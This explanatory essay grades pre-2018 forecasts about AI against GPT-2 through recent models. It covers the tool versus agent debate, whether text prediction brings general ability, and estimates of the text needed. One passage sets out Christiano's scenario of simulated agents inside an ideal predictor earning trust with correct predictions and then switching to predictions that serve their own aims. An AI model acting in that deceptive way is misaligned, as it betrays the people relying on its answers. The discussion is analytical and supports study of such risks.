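Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell did not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's organisation. One of his reasons was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, an objection that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

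Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it or ask for another. He said tools and agents both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool reports it and its likely consequences. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI were a tool, a person would see both plans before either was carried out.

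Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture" of general AI. Practically all software could already run as a tool, and it kept overtaking people in new areas without becoming an agent. He also disputed the popular idea that general AI would emerge from a program rewriting its own code, and expected that kind of self-improvement to arrive with strong general AI or after it.

Karnofsky's expectation that capable tools would come before capable agents is *borne out* by all three GPT models. In their basic form they produce text and stop, and a person decides what to do with it. Broad ability also came before self-improvement, as he expected. His expectation that a tool would give people a clear view of its reasoning is *not borne out*. GPT-4 has no list of actions and scores to inspect, only calculations spread over an enormous number of weights. Yudkowsky was more accurate in 2008,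 when he warned that neural networks were opaque and would be hard to make transparent. But that year he also mocked the hope that such networks would become intelligent because they resembled the brain, and he gave no sign of expecting them to get as far as they have.

Karnofsky gets the grade *never claimed* on whether predicting text would produce a general tool. His examples included Siri, the quiz-playing program Watson and the chess program Rybka, each built for its own purpose.

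### Why a tool might not remain one

In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that the distinction between tool AI and agent AI was simple in English but would be much harder to express in mathematics. A general planner can't score every possible action, so it has to invent promising ones, and its users may be unable to check the results. For example, the full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible moves. Requiring plans that people can understand doesn't remove the problem, because the machine then has to model its users and choose what to tell them.

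He also denied that most software requires a person's approval before it acts. A car adjusts its stability control without the driver's approval, and a high-frequency trading program trades too fast for a person to approve each order.

A systems administrator made a similar point from his own work in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He called the move from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression just in process automation". The essayist Gwern Branwen developed the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would have a commercial advantage because waiting for people is slow. They would also become more capable, because a system that can choose what to look up, calculate or try next will usually find better answers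 than one that can't.

### Bostrom's oracles and tools

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, told a mailing list in *Re: Passive AI* (2005) that he had no settled opinion on whether building an oracle, an AI that answers questions, was the best option. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes oracles from genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own. He defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as a reader quotes him in *Superintelligence 16*, a discussion from an online reading group. Katja Grace's summary for the same group, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), adds that more or less any of these types could imitate the others. They therefore differ more in how people would try to control them than in what they could ultimately do.

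Bostrom called building an oracle that could answer questions on any subject in ordinary language "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI. He added that anyone who could do this could probably also build an AI with a decent understanding of what people intend, as well as what they say. GPT-4 bears out this link. It can answer questions on most subjects and usually works out what a vaguely worded request means. GPT-3 was less reliable, and might continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training did much to fix this.

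Bostrom's warning about tools is harder to grade. Readers in the group understood him to mean that a powerful enough search for solutions behaves much like a goal and could even create an agent along the way. One reader replied that he could pause an ordinary problem-solving program and predict its next step exactly. He thought that only opaque methods, such as neural networks, could produce an agent by accident. The GPT models are neural networks, and training is a search through possible weights, so this reader's exception covers the systems that succeeded. But a base model that writes a scheming character's lines is not necessarily scheming, and GPT-2 to GPT-4 give no clear example of the accident Bostrom had in mind. Bostrom gets the grade *never claimed* on whether predicting text would produce an oracle.

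### Known methods and strange programs

Jacob Cannell came closer to the mechanism in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on LessWrong. He argued that the brain learns most of what it can do by a general method, rather than relying on a specialised module evolved for each ability. Part of his evidence was that the same brain tissue can serve different uses. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally processes sound, that region began to process vision. If Cannell was right, engineers would need a good general learning method and a great deal of computing power, but not a separate design for each skill.

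Cannell's view of the mechanism is *borne out* for the GPT models, which use one network and one training method for translation, arithmetic and poetry. However, the learning machine he described had senses and rewards like an animal's, and he *never claimed* that text would be enough.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion about methods in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016). He thought people might build general AI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He named neural networks, imitation of people and reinforcement learning as possible ingredients. He presented this route as a possibility worth preparing for, and that claim is *borne out*. The transformer, introduced a year later, did not come from a new theory of intelligence. Christiano did not single out text prediction. He contributed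 more directly to GPT-4's post-training, which builds on the 2017 research he led on learning from human preferences.

In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), Christiano argued that agents might influence even Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Some of the short programs it considers simulate whole universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings could evolve in one of these universes and realise that a predictor might be reading symbols from a particular place in it. They could put correct predictions there until the predictor gave their program a lot of weight, then switch to predictions that served their own aims when someone was relying on the predictor for an important decision.

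An honest program has the apparent advantage of not needing to simulate anyone's scheming, but it needs extra bits to specify which of countless sequences it is predicting. The beings could save some of those bits by working out which sequences matter most and concentrating on them. This takes Yudkowsky's answer to Legg much further, because nobody has to ask the predictor about a hostile AI. Christiano's argument concerns an ideal predictor that searches all programs, which no GPT model does, so his grade for real language models is *never claimed*.

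### Hanson's babblers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the most direct forecast about text. In his 2017 blog post *Better Babblers*, he wrote that he tried to teach his students a deep structure of concepts, but most of them mainly learned which words go together. They gave the wrong answer whenever the right one didn't match those associations. Hanson called this kind of talk babbling and thought it was enough for polite conversation and many inspirational lectures. He expected machines to get gradually better at it, so that schools would have trouble keeping out machine-written imitations of weak student essays.

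The forecast about essays came true, as teachers found when ChatGPT was released in 2022. Much of GPT-2's output could also fairly be called babbling. For example, the sample OpenAI used to showcase the model describes unicorns with four horns each.

GPT-4 does more than babble by Hanson's own standard, an exam that can't be passed on word associations. His colleague Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on a labour economics exam in January 2023 and bet that no AI would reliably get A's on such exams before 2029. About two months later he gave GPT-4 an A. This is only one professor marking a few answers, but he had a financial interest in giving a low mark. Hanson's post is therefore *partly borne out* as a description of where better prediction would lead. He was right about the fluency. He didn't suggest that similar methods would soon take machines beyond babbling, though he didn't say this was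 impossible.

### After the tools became agents

By 2026, developers were routinely using language models as agents that search the web, write and run programs, and work for long periods with little supervision. Karnofsky's view of the tool as the default picture of general AI therefore gets a lower grade, *partly borne out*. He was right that tools would come first, but the tool stage was short. In his own two-step account, a developer could turn a tool into an agent just by having it carry out an action instead of reporting it. Companies now sell agents as ordinary products, although in 2012 he thought that anyone who let a powerful AI act before being very sure it would be helpful would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of shortsighted greed.

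Legg, Gwern and the systems administrator forecast that tools would turn into agents, and their forecasts are *borne out*. Yudkowsky's argument also looks better than it did in 2023, because the strongest systems choose what information to gather and which approach to try. His grade is still *partly borne out*, because GPT-3 had acquired broad abilities before anyone trained it to pursue goals.

In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum from before agents had become common, one commenter judged both sides of the debate "fairly wrong". AI had become more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but it was also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised the commenter, who had expected so much general ability to require agency. Another commenter thought that agents were still on the way. This commenter would admit to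 having been very wrong if the leading systems were "basically autocomplete" in five years, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning as they went, and no coordinated slowdown explained it. Within three years, systems were taking long series of actions without people.

Karnofsky had moved towards the institute's concerns by 2022, when he published the essay *Why Would AI "Aim" to Defeat Humanity?* Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get, and that he was no longer sure how far more layers could take it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published soon afterwards, he argued that predicting everything people write is harder than writing it, so the task of predicting human text does not limit a model to human intelligence.

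## Did better prediction bring general ability?

Yudkowsky's argument about GPTs concerns how hard it is to predict human text. Whether a network trained to predict it also gains other abilities is an empirical question. GPT-2 and GPT-3 provide the best evidence, because OpenAI trained each in several sizes and published results for every size.

### GPT-2 learns tasks from web pages

Web pages contain incidental examples of translation. One page in GPT-2's training text quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that knows some French can better predict "parfum", so training on this quote slightly strengthens its French.

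Radford and colleagues tested whether enough of these lessons together produce an ability. They did not train GPT-2 for any specific task and used only its input to indicate what they wanted. For translation, they wrote several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then a new sentence and an equals sign. For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue.

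GPT-2's results were mixed. On questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 89 for people. It matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, though it often used crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered only 4.1 per cent of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up managed 30 to 50 per cent.

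GPT-2 also translated poorly from French, scoring 11.5 on a 100-point scale, while the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. But Radford and colleagues were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to remove every page that wasn't in English from its training text. When they searched that text, they found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier systems trained without translated examples had used.

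GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, so these abilities came from prediction, and memorised answers explain little of them. GPT-2 got 70.7 per cent right on 273 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the training text revealed the answer to only one of them. Radford and colleagues also trained four sizes of model on the same text. The larger models predicted it better and generally did better on the tasks, and the largest answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest.

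### GPT-3 learns from examples in its input

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or as many examples as would fit in its input. The scores below are percentages, except in the first row, which uses the same 100-point measure as GPT-2's score of 55.

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
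| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Recovering a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

College applicants had averaged 57 per cent on the analogies. The trivia score with many examples was a record for systems that could not look anything up, including those trained specifically for the task.

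Examples helped most with removing stray symbols from a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". This task is so artificial that it probably never appeared in GPT-3's training data, so the model seems to have learned it from the examples in its prompt. For translation, the examples can only have indicated which of GPT-3's existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues thought most tasks fell between these extremes but could not say where.

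Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3. Most scores rose smoothly with size, but arithmetic scores jumped at the largest size. The version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit sums right and less than 10 per cent of anything harder. The full model, with 175 billion, got every two-digit addition right, along with 80 per cent of three-digit additions and 94 per cent of three-digit subtractions. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

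GPT-3 was much more general than any system before it, but it still had odd gaps. It did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions like whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

### GPT-4 takes exams

OpenAI's technical report put GPT-4 at around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at around the bottom 10 per cent. Eric Martínez argued in 2024 that the comparison group contained too many people who were retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that GPT-4 would place below the 69th percentile overall, and near the 48th on the essays, among people who took the exam in July, when most candidates are sitting it for the first time. That is still a big improvement on GPT-3.5. But in competitive programming GPT-4 ranked in the bottom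 5 per cent.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored 73.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions before post-training and 74.0 per cent after, so post-training can't explain the scores. But OpenAI has kept the training data secret, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over GPT-3 came from better prediction in general and how much from, say, a larger share of textbooks.

### Thirty-one models and a straight line

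*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, provided a broader test by comparing 31 public base models from many developers, of which 19 were general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. The researchers collected about 100 million characters each of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode the text, then compared this with its average score on 12 benchmarks in the corresponding areas.

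In each area the correlation was about −0.95, negative because fewer bits mean better prediction. A straight line therefore accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the variation in scores within each area. Across all three areas together the correlation was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the line by about three percentage points, which is a close fit for models with different designs, vocabularies and training data.

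How closely compression tracked test scores depended on the kind of text. Compression of web pages was a much weaker guide to mathematics scores, and compression of code was a weaker guide to general knowledge. This suggests that a model gains ability in the areas it learns to predict well, which is a narrower claim than that good models are good at everything.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison for code with newer models, more programming languages, and tasks such as repairing and explaining programs. They found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself. On their curve, each saving of 0.1 bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so later savings add more points. A model might go from 20 to 30 to 45, whereas on a straight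 line it would go from 20 to 30 to 40.

They prefer this curve because its typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for the straight line. But they appear to have measured one error on the logarithm of the score and the other on the score itself, so the two are hard to compare. The curve also can't continue indefinitely, since no model can score more than 100 per cent. In both studies, models that compress code better are also better at working with it, but the exact shape of the relation is less certain.

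There is some reason to expect later gains in prediction to matter more than earlier ones. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how a model improves during training. The model's error starts at 8 bits per character and falls to about 5 once it learns which letters are common. Learning spelling and word associations brings the error below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains are tiny, like the space saved by predicting the right answers when compressing an exam. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has to guess between "he" and "she" wastes one bit, which is less than 0.02 bits per character averaged over the sentence. Gwern concluded that these last small gains reflect the deepest understanding.

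### What a correlation across models cannot prove

A company with more money can train a bigger model for longer on cleaner text. This could improve both prediction and exam scores, even if neither improvement caused the other. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 comparisons rule out differences in training text as an explanation, because models of every size were trained on the same text, but they can't separate the effect of better prediction from the effect of size.

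The two measures also overlap. One of the 12 benchmarks is itself a test of prediction, because Huang and colleagues counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer. The 31 models are also not all independent, since seven of the general-purpose ones are versions of Meta's Llama.

Huang and colleagues also studied only well-trained models, because the scores of weak ones are mostly noise. The linear relationship they found may therefore not hold for models in which an ability has yet to appear. In mathematics, they excluded Alibaba's Qwen models after finding signs that these had been trained on benchmark questions. Excluding them was sensible, but the case also shows that such training can raise a model's score without making it better at predicting anything else.

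Even so, greater size and more data could give base models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 new abilities only by changing what they learned from predicting text. The correlation is evidence that this wasn't limited to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't establish that a given reduction in bits will always bring the same gain in ability.

### LeCun and the path-finding puzzle

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is the best-known critic of the idea that predicting text leads to human-level intelligence. He accepts prediction as a way for machines to learn. In a 2016 talk he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. But he was thinking of machines that learn how the world works, largely from video. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still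 considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

One of his arguments is that errors compound, because a language model must continue from what it has already written. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that this shows only that a model may fail to carry out a good plan. A program that checked the output could spot the mistake, go back and try again. The argument also assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer, but a person who takes a wrong turn can often get back on the route.

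Bachmann and Nagarajan think there is a deeper problem, which is that training on the next token can prevent a model from learning to plan in the first place. They demonstrated it with a puzzle. Several paths lead away from a central point and never meet. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, together with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and the links form two paths:

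- 7 → 3 → 12 → 5
- 7 → 9 → 4 → 8

The answer is 7, 9, 4, 8. During training, the model is given the correct earlier numbers when it predicts each one. To predict 4, it only needs to find the link that starts at 9, and it gets the final 8 in the same way. Neither step requires using the goal. The only hard choice is the first, between 3 and 9, and the model must make it before it is given any of the path.

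The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because the only link to 8 comes from 4, and the only link to 4 comes from 9. A model could learn this method from the complete answer, since each number on the path is a clue to one step of the search. But once the model has learned to copy links, it predicts the later numbers perfectly and has nothing more to learn from them. It then has to discover the entire backward search from whether it got the first number right, and a search with one wrong step is usually no better than a guess.

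That is what happened when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including a version of GPT-2 that had already trained on web text, on up to 200,000 of these puzzles. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly, but on new ones they picked a path at random. They were right about half the time with two paths and about a fifth of the time with five. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

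The experiment is convincing because the test puzzles were exactly the same kind as the training puzzles, and because small changes fixed the problem. The models learned the task when they had to write the path backwards. On some of the easier puzzles, they also learned it when they had to predict the whole path without seeing any of the correct answer.

Writing the path backwards fixes the failure but is still next-token prediction, so the failure depends on the order in which the text presents the answer. A model that wrote out some working before it answered could search backwards from the goal and then reverse the path. But much human writing also leaves out the working. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that a model trained on novels may learn to write endings that follow from earlier events without learning to plan those events with an ending in mind.

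LeCun's conclusion is about human-level intelligence, so no present system can refute it. The argument about compounding errors has weakened, because language models now work through long programming tasks and correct many of their own mistakes. But their developers didn't achieve this by prediction alone, which partly supports his view.

### What post-training added

Brown and colleagues themselves wrote in 2020 that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They said this was partly because training gives every token equal weight, however trivial. They suggested training models on goals learned from people, using reinforcement learning and adding images, and developers later did all three.

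The early gains were mostly in usefulness. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large. The small model was much better at doing what people asked, though it was not more knowledgeable. Xuyang and colleagues found something similar when they briefly trained base models to put their code in the right format, using about 5,000 examples drawn from material the models had probably already been trained on. On one test, the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B fell from 136 to 1. This training presumably didn't teach the model to program, so its earlier score had understated its ability.

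Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is stronger evidence that prediction alone was not enough. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent, and it began to write long solutions in which it checked its own work.

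Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked that year whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. To take a more extreme case, suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves half of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the base model solves about 2 per cent of the problems and the trained model solves half. With 256 attempts, the base model solves over 99 per cent and the trained model still solves half. Their results suggest that the training had mostly concentrated the models on solutions they could already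 find.

Other researchers objected that the method gives a base model too much credit, because it can also reach the right number by luck in hundreds of attempts. But Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some puzzles the original never solved in any number of attempts. However, the original model had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, so it was not a pure text predictor.

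An experiment from Carnegie Mellon University in December 2025 helps reconcile these findings. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue used artificial reasoning problems, which let them control what a model had seen before reinforcement learning. That training produced real gains when the problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do, provided the earlier training had included at least some of the relevant material.

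This makes sense because the method reinforces successful attempts, and a model that never succeeds provides none. If a model sometimes succeeds, training can make success routine and then move on to problems that were previously out of reach. "Drawing out" therefore describes a short course of such training fairly well, but becomes less accurate as training gets longer.

### The grades for direction and mechanism

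The grade for direction stays at *borne out* for Hinton and Legg, who expected better prediction to bring wider ability. GPT-3 is enough to support them, even without post-training. The stronger claim that predicting text would be sufficient for general intelligence is at best *partly borne out*. Developers had to add other kinds of training before text predictors could reason reliably and do long-term work, and nobody has shown that prediction alone would have been enough.

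Of the pre-2018 proposals about mechanism, Schmidhuber's best fits the systems of 2026. He advised training a network to predict first, because this would make later learning from rewards easier. DeepSeek's result comes close to demonstrating this directly. LeCun's cake analogy also puts prediction before learning from rewards. It holds for GPT-4, whose exam knowledge came mainly from prediction, but it fits later systems less well because learning from rewards, the cherry on the cake, plays a much larger part in their training.

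None of these forecasts specified how good prediction would have to be before a given ability appeared. Gwern wrote in 2020 that he knew of no one who had predicted, in numbers, the point at which such abilities emerged.

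## How much text did it take?

Several people before 2018 estimated how much memory or training text a capable machine would need. The best-known estimates are equivalent to around a billion characters of text, or about a thousand long novels. GPT-3 was trained on roughly a thousand times as much text.

### Turing and Landauer on memory

In the paper that proposed the Turing test, Turing (1950) cited estimates that the brain stores between 10^10 and 10^15 bits. He favoured the lower estimates and thought the brain used most of this storage to remember what things look like. He therefore said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to do well in the test, at least against a blind man. For comparison, he put the capacity of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10^9 bits. Mahoney later wrote that Turing had not explained his 10^9 figure, which is a little unfair, though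 Turing's reasoning is loose.

Turing calculated that about 60 programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, might produce such a machine's program in 50 years. That comes to about 1.1 × 10^9 digits. He preferred a quicker method, which was to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. As a first approximation, he assumed that this education would take about as much work as a human child's. That assumption is his clearest claim about data scale, and it is *not borne out*, since the GPT models needed far more text than any child encounters.

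In 1986 Thomas Landauer, who later applied latent semantic analysis to vocabulary tests, estimated how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and were tested on it later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. For example, someone who can always pick the right picture out of eight has retained at least 3 bits about it. Landauer often compared the participants with people who had never seen the material, to allow for good guesses.

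Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used several methods to estimate that people remember around 10^9 bits. People retained about 2 bits per second, whatever the material, so someone awake 16 hours a day for 70 years, or about 1.5 billion seconds, would retain 3 billion bits before any forgetting. Landauer also speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them. If so, a machine with only 10^9 bits might hold everything a person knows and still be worse at using it. Landauer gets the grade *never claimed* on how much text a machine would need, because he was measuring people.

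### Mahoney extends a trend

In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, a web page from around 2000 about his doctoral research, Mahoney tried to estimate the size of the problem without solving it. He plotted more than 30 published language models, many of them compression programs, by size and bits per character. He took a model's minimum size to be the size of its training text after the model had compressed it. A model that trained on 10^8 characters and needs 2 bits per character therefore has a size of at least 2 × 10^8 bits.

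Larger models generally predicted better, so Mahoney extended the trend until it reached Shannon's range for human prediction, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. He concluded that reaching that range would require about 10^8 to 10^10 characters of training text. At roughly 1 bit per character, the model would occupy 10^8 to 10^10 bits, a range with Turing's figure in the middle.

The answer spans a factor of 100 largely because Shannon's range is so wide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 1.7 bits per character after training on 10 million characters, and that each tenfold increase in text saves another 0.4 bits. It would reach 1.3 bits after 100 million characters but need more than 5 billion to reach 0.6. Mahoney acknowledged this uncertainty. He would also have preferred to find the trend by training one good model on increasing amounts of text, rather than by comparing models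 built by different people. The only series of that kind on his plot came from Hector, a compressor that could not learn grammar or meaning.

Mahoney's estimate of the text needed to reach Shannon's range was quite good. Before GPT-2, the record on text8 was 1.08 bits per character, which is well within the range. It was set by a network trained on only about 90 million characters of the same Wikipedia text, though training and testing on the same source made this easier. However, that network could do little except continue encyclopaedia articles. Mahoney had written that his plot suggested "the AI problem is close to being solved", but reaching Shannon's range did not solve it. His forecast on data scale is *partly borne out*.

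### Why Mahoney didn't want more than a gigabyte

When Mahoney later chose a gigabyte of Wikipedia for his compression benchmark, he cited Turing's and Landauer's figures as well as his own estimate of a lifetime's language. He didn't use more partly because the best compressors build up statistics as they go, and a computer with a gigabyte of memory would have had to discard some of those statistics on a larger file.

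Mahoney's main reason was that a larger collection would lead to worse models. People can judge a sentence they have never seen by applying what they know about grammar and meaning. With a collection as large as Google's, he argued, a program could instead count how often the sentence occurred. It would not need to learn grammar or meaning, and its training set would be "unnecessarily large".

This fear is *not borne out*, though it was reasonable when most language models worked by counting. Most sentences are new however much text a program has stored, so a model still gains from learning patterns that apply to all sentences. GPT-3 was trained on over a thousand times as much text as Mahoney's limit, and it could use a word that Brown and colleagues had just invented. Mahoney was right that such a training set would be inefficient, at least compared with a child's.

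### Models that had learned all they could

Rosenfeld reported an informal estimate from IBM that bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, stop improving after several hundred million words. Trigram models were likely to stop after a few billion. He therefore expected little from more text, even though he thought the amount online would keep growing exponentially.

These limits apply to the models rather than to text in general. Once a trigram model has good estimates for the pairs of words that matter, another billion words will mostly confirm them. It can't use the extra text to learn what a paragraph is about, because it has nowhere to store that information.

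Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, estimated how much recorded speech a machine would need to recognise words as well as people do. In one set of published results, a system got 26.4 per cent of words wrong after training on 8 hours of news broadcasts and 21.0 per cent wrong after 140 hours. Each tenfold increase in training data therefore cut the error rate by a little over 4 percentage points. At that rate, eliminating the remaining errors would take nearly five more tenfold increases, or about 10 million hours of speech. The most favourable results gave an estimate of 600,000 hours.

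Roger Moore estimated that an 80-year-old has heard about 150,000 hours of speech, so the machine would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. He called this "a fantastic amount of speech" and concluded that researchers needed methods that learned more from the same data. In 2022 OpenAI trained Whisper, a transformer for speech recognition, on 680,000 hours, near the low end of Moore's range, and reported that it approached human accuracy. Moore was right that better methods were needed, but the amount of data he considered fantastic could be obtained. The match with his range is partly luck, because his estimate extended a straight line to zero errors, and the trend can't continue that far.

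### The estimates on one scale

An English word, with the space after it, averages about six characters, and a token in a GPT model averages about four. At 120 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 7,200 words, or about 43,000 characters. Memory is harder to convert into an amount of text, because a learner may read far more than it retains. The table uses Mahoney's assumption that text compresses to about 1 bit per character, so 10^9 bits could hold a billion characters.

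For GPT-3, the table uses the 300 billion tokens that Brown and colleagues reported. The AI Index's smaller figure of 570 gigabytes covers only part of the training text, a filtered collection of web pages. The figures for recent open models come from two Chinese companies, Alibaba, which released Qwen3 in 2025, and Z.ai, which released GLM-5 in 2026. Both models trained on a good deal of computer code and text in languages other than English, so their conversions are especially rough. OpenAI has not disclosed how much text it used for GPT-4.

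| Estimate or model | Original figure | Billions of characters |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 bits of memory | 1 |
| Landauer, 1986 | About 10^9 bits of memory | 1 |
| Mahoney, about 2000 | 10^8 to 10^10 characters | 0.1 to 10 |
| Rosenfeld, 2000, bigram models | Several hundred million words | 2 to 5 |
| Rosenfeld, 2000, trigram models | A few billion words | About 20 |
| Moore, 2003, speech recognition | 600,000 to 10 million hours | 26 to 430 |
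| GPT-2, 2019 | 40 gigabytes | 40 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 300 billion tokens | 1,200 |
| Qwen3, 2025 | 36 trillion tokens | 144,000 |
| GLM-5, 2026 | 28.5 trillion tokens | 114,000 |

GPT-2 trained on four times as much text as the top of Mahoney's range, GPT-3 on 120 times as much, and Qwen3 on more than 14,000 times as much.

Turing's figure of 10^9 bits also looks low as an estimate of memory. GPT-3's weights take up about 2.8 × 10^12 bits, at 16 bits each. GPT-Neo-125M would fit into 10^9 bits with its weights rounded to 8 bits, and it predicts text better than people do, but it comes nowhere near passing for a person in conversation. The large models don't rule out Turing's figure, since a better-designed program of that size might still succeed.

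### Why the estimates were low

Turing, Landauer and Mahoney all used one person as the standard. Mahoney's gigabyte was probably too small even for one person, because Moore's 150,000 hours of speech come to about 6.5 billion characters. GPT-3 trained on nearly 200 times that much. A lifetime's language was a poor guide to how much text a machine would need to learn from text alone, because a person also learns by seeing and doing things, and only has to know what one person knows. GPT-3 had to predict text by millions of people about every subject they wrote about.

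Rosenfeld's figures and the trend Mahoney extended both came from models that could make only limited use of more text. Miller and Chomsky had likewise reasoned from word-counting models when they argued that no child could learn a billion parameters. Early neural networks had a similar limit because they were small, so ten times as much text barely helped the 2011 network by Sutskever and colleagues. The benefit of huge training sets became clear only once models were big enough to use them.

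### What 10 or 100 million words can teach

OpenAI may have used more text than it needed. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tried to separate what a model can learn from a little text from what it learns only from a lot. They tested versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the standard version, trained on about 30 billion.

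In one experiment, they trained a small classifier on each frozen model's internal values to identify features such as which words were nouns. For grammatical features, about 10 million words were enough to close 90 per cent of the gap between the worst and best models they tested, though this doesn't imply that the best one had mastered grammar. Features related to meaning were still improving slightly after 100 million words. On a test of what pronouns refer to, which often requires common sense, scores rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

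Zhang and colleagues also used BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability in each of 67,000 pairs. Models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 percentage points of people, and increasing the training text to 30 billion words added only 6 points. The models learned agreement between words mostly as the training text grew from 1 million to 10 million words, but needed more text to learn how question words relate to the rest of a sentence. No model properly learned the rule that makes "Nobody ate more than two cookies" sound right but not "Nobody ate at least two cookies".

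The results were very different when they trained the models further on broader tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Scores on most of these tasks rose fastest after the first billion words and were still rising at 30 billion. Grammar therefore seems to need an amount of text within Mahoney's range, while much of the knowledge and reasoning that made GPT-3 useful needs far more, at least with this kind of training.

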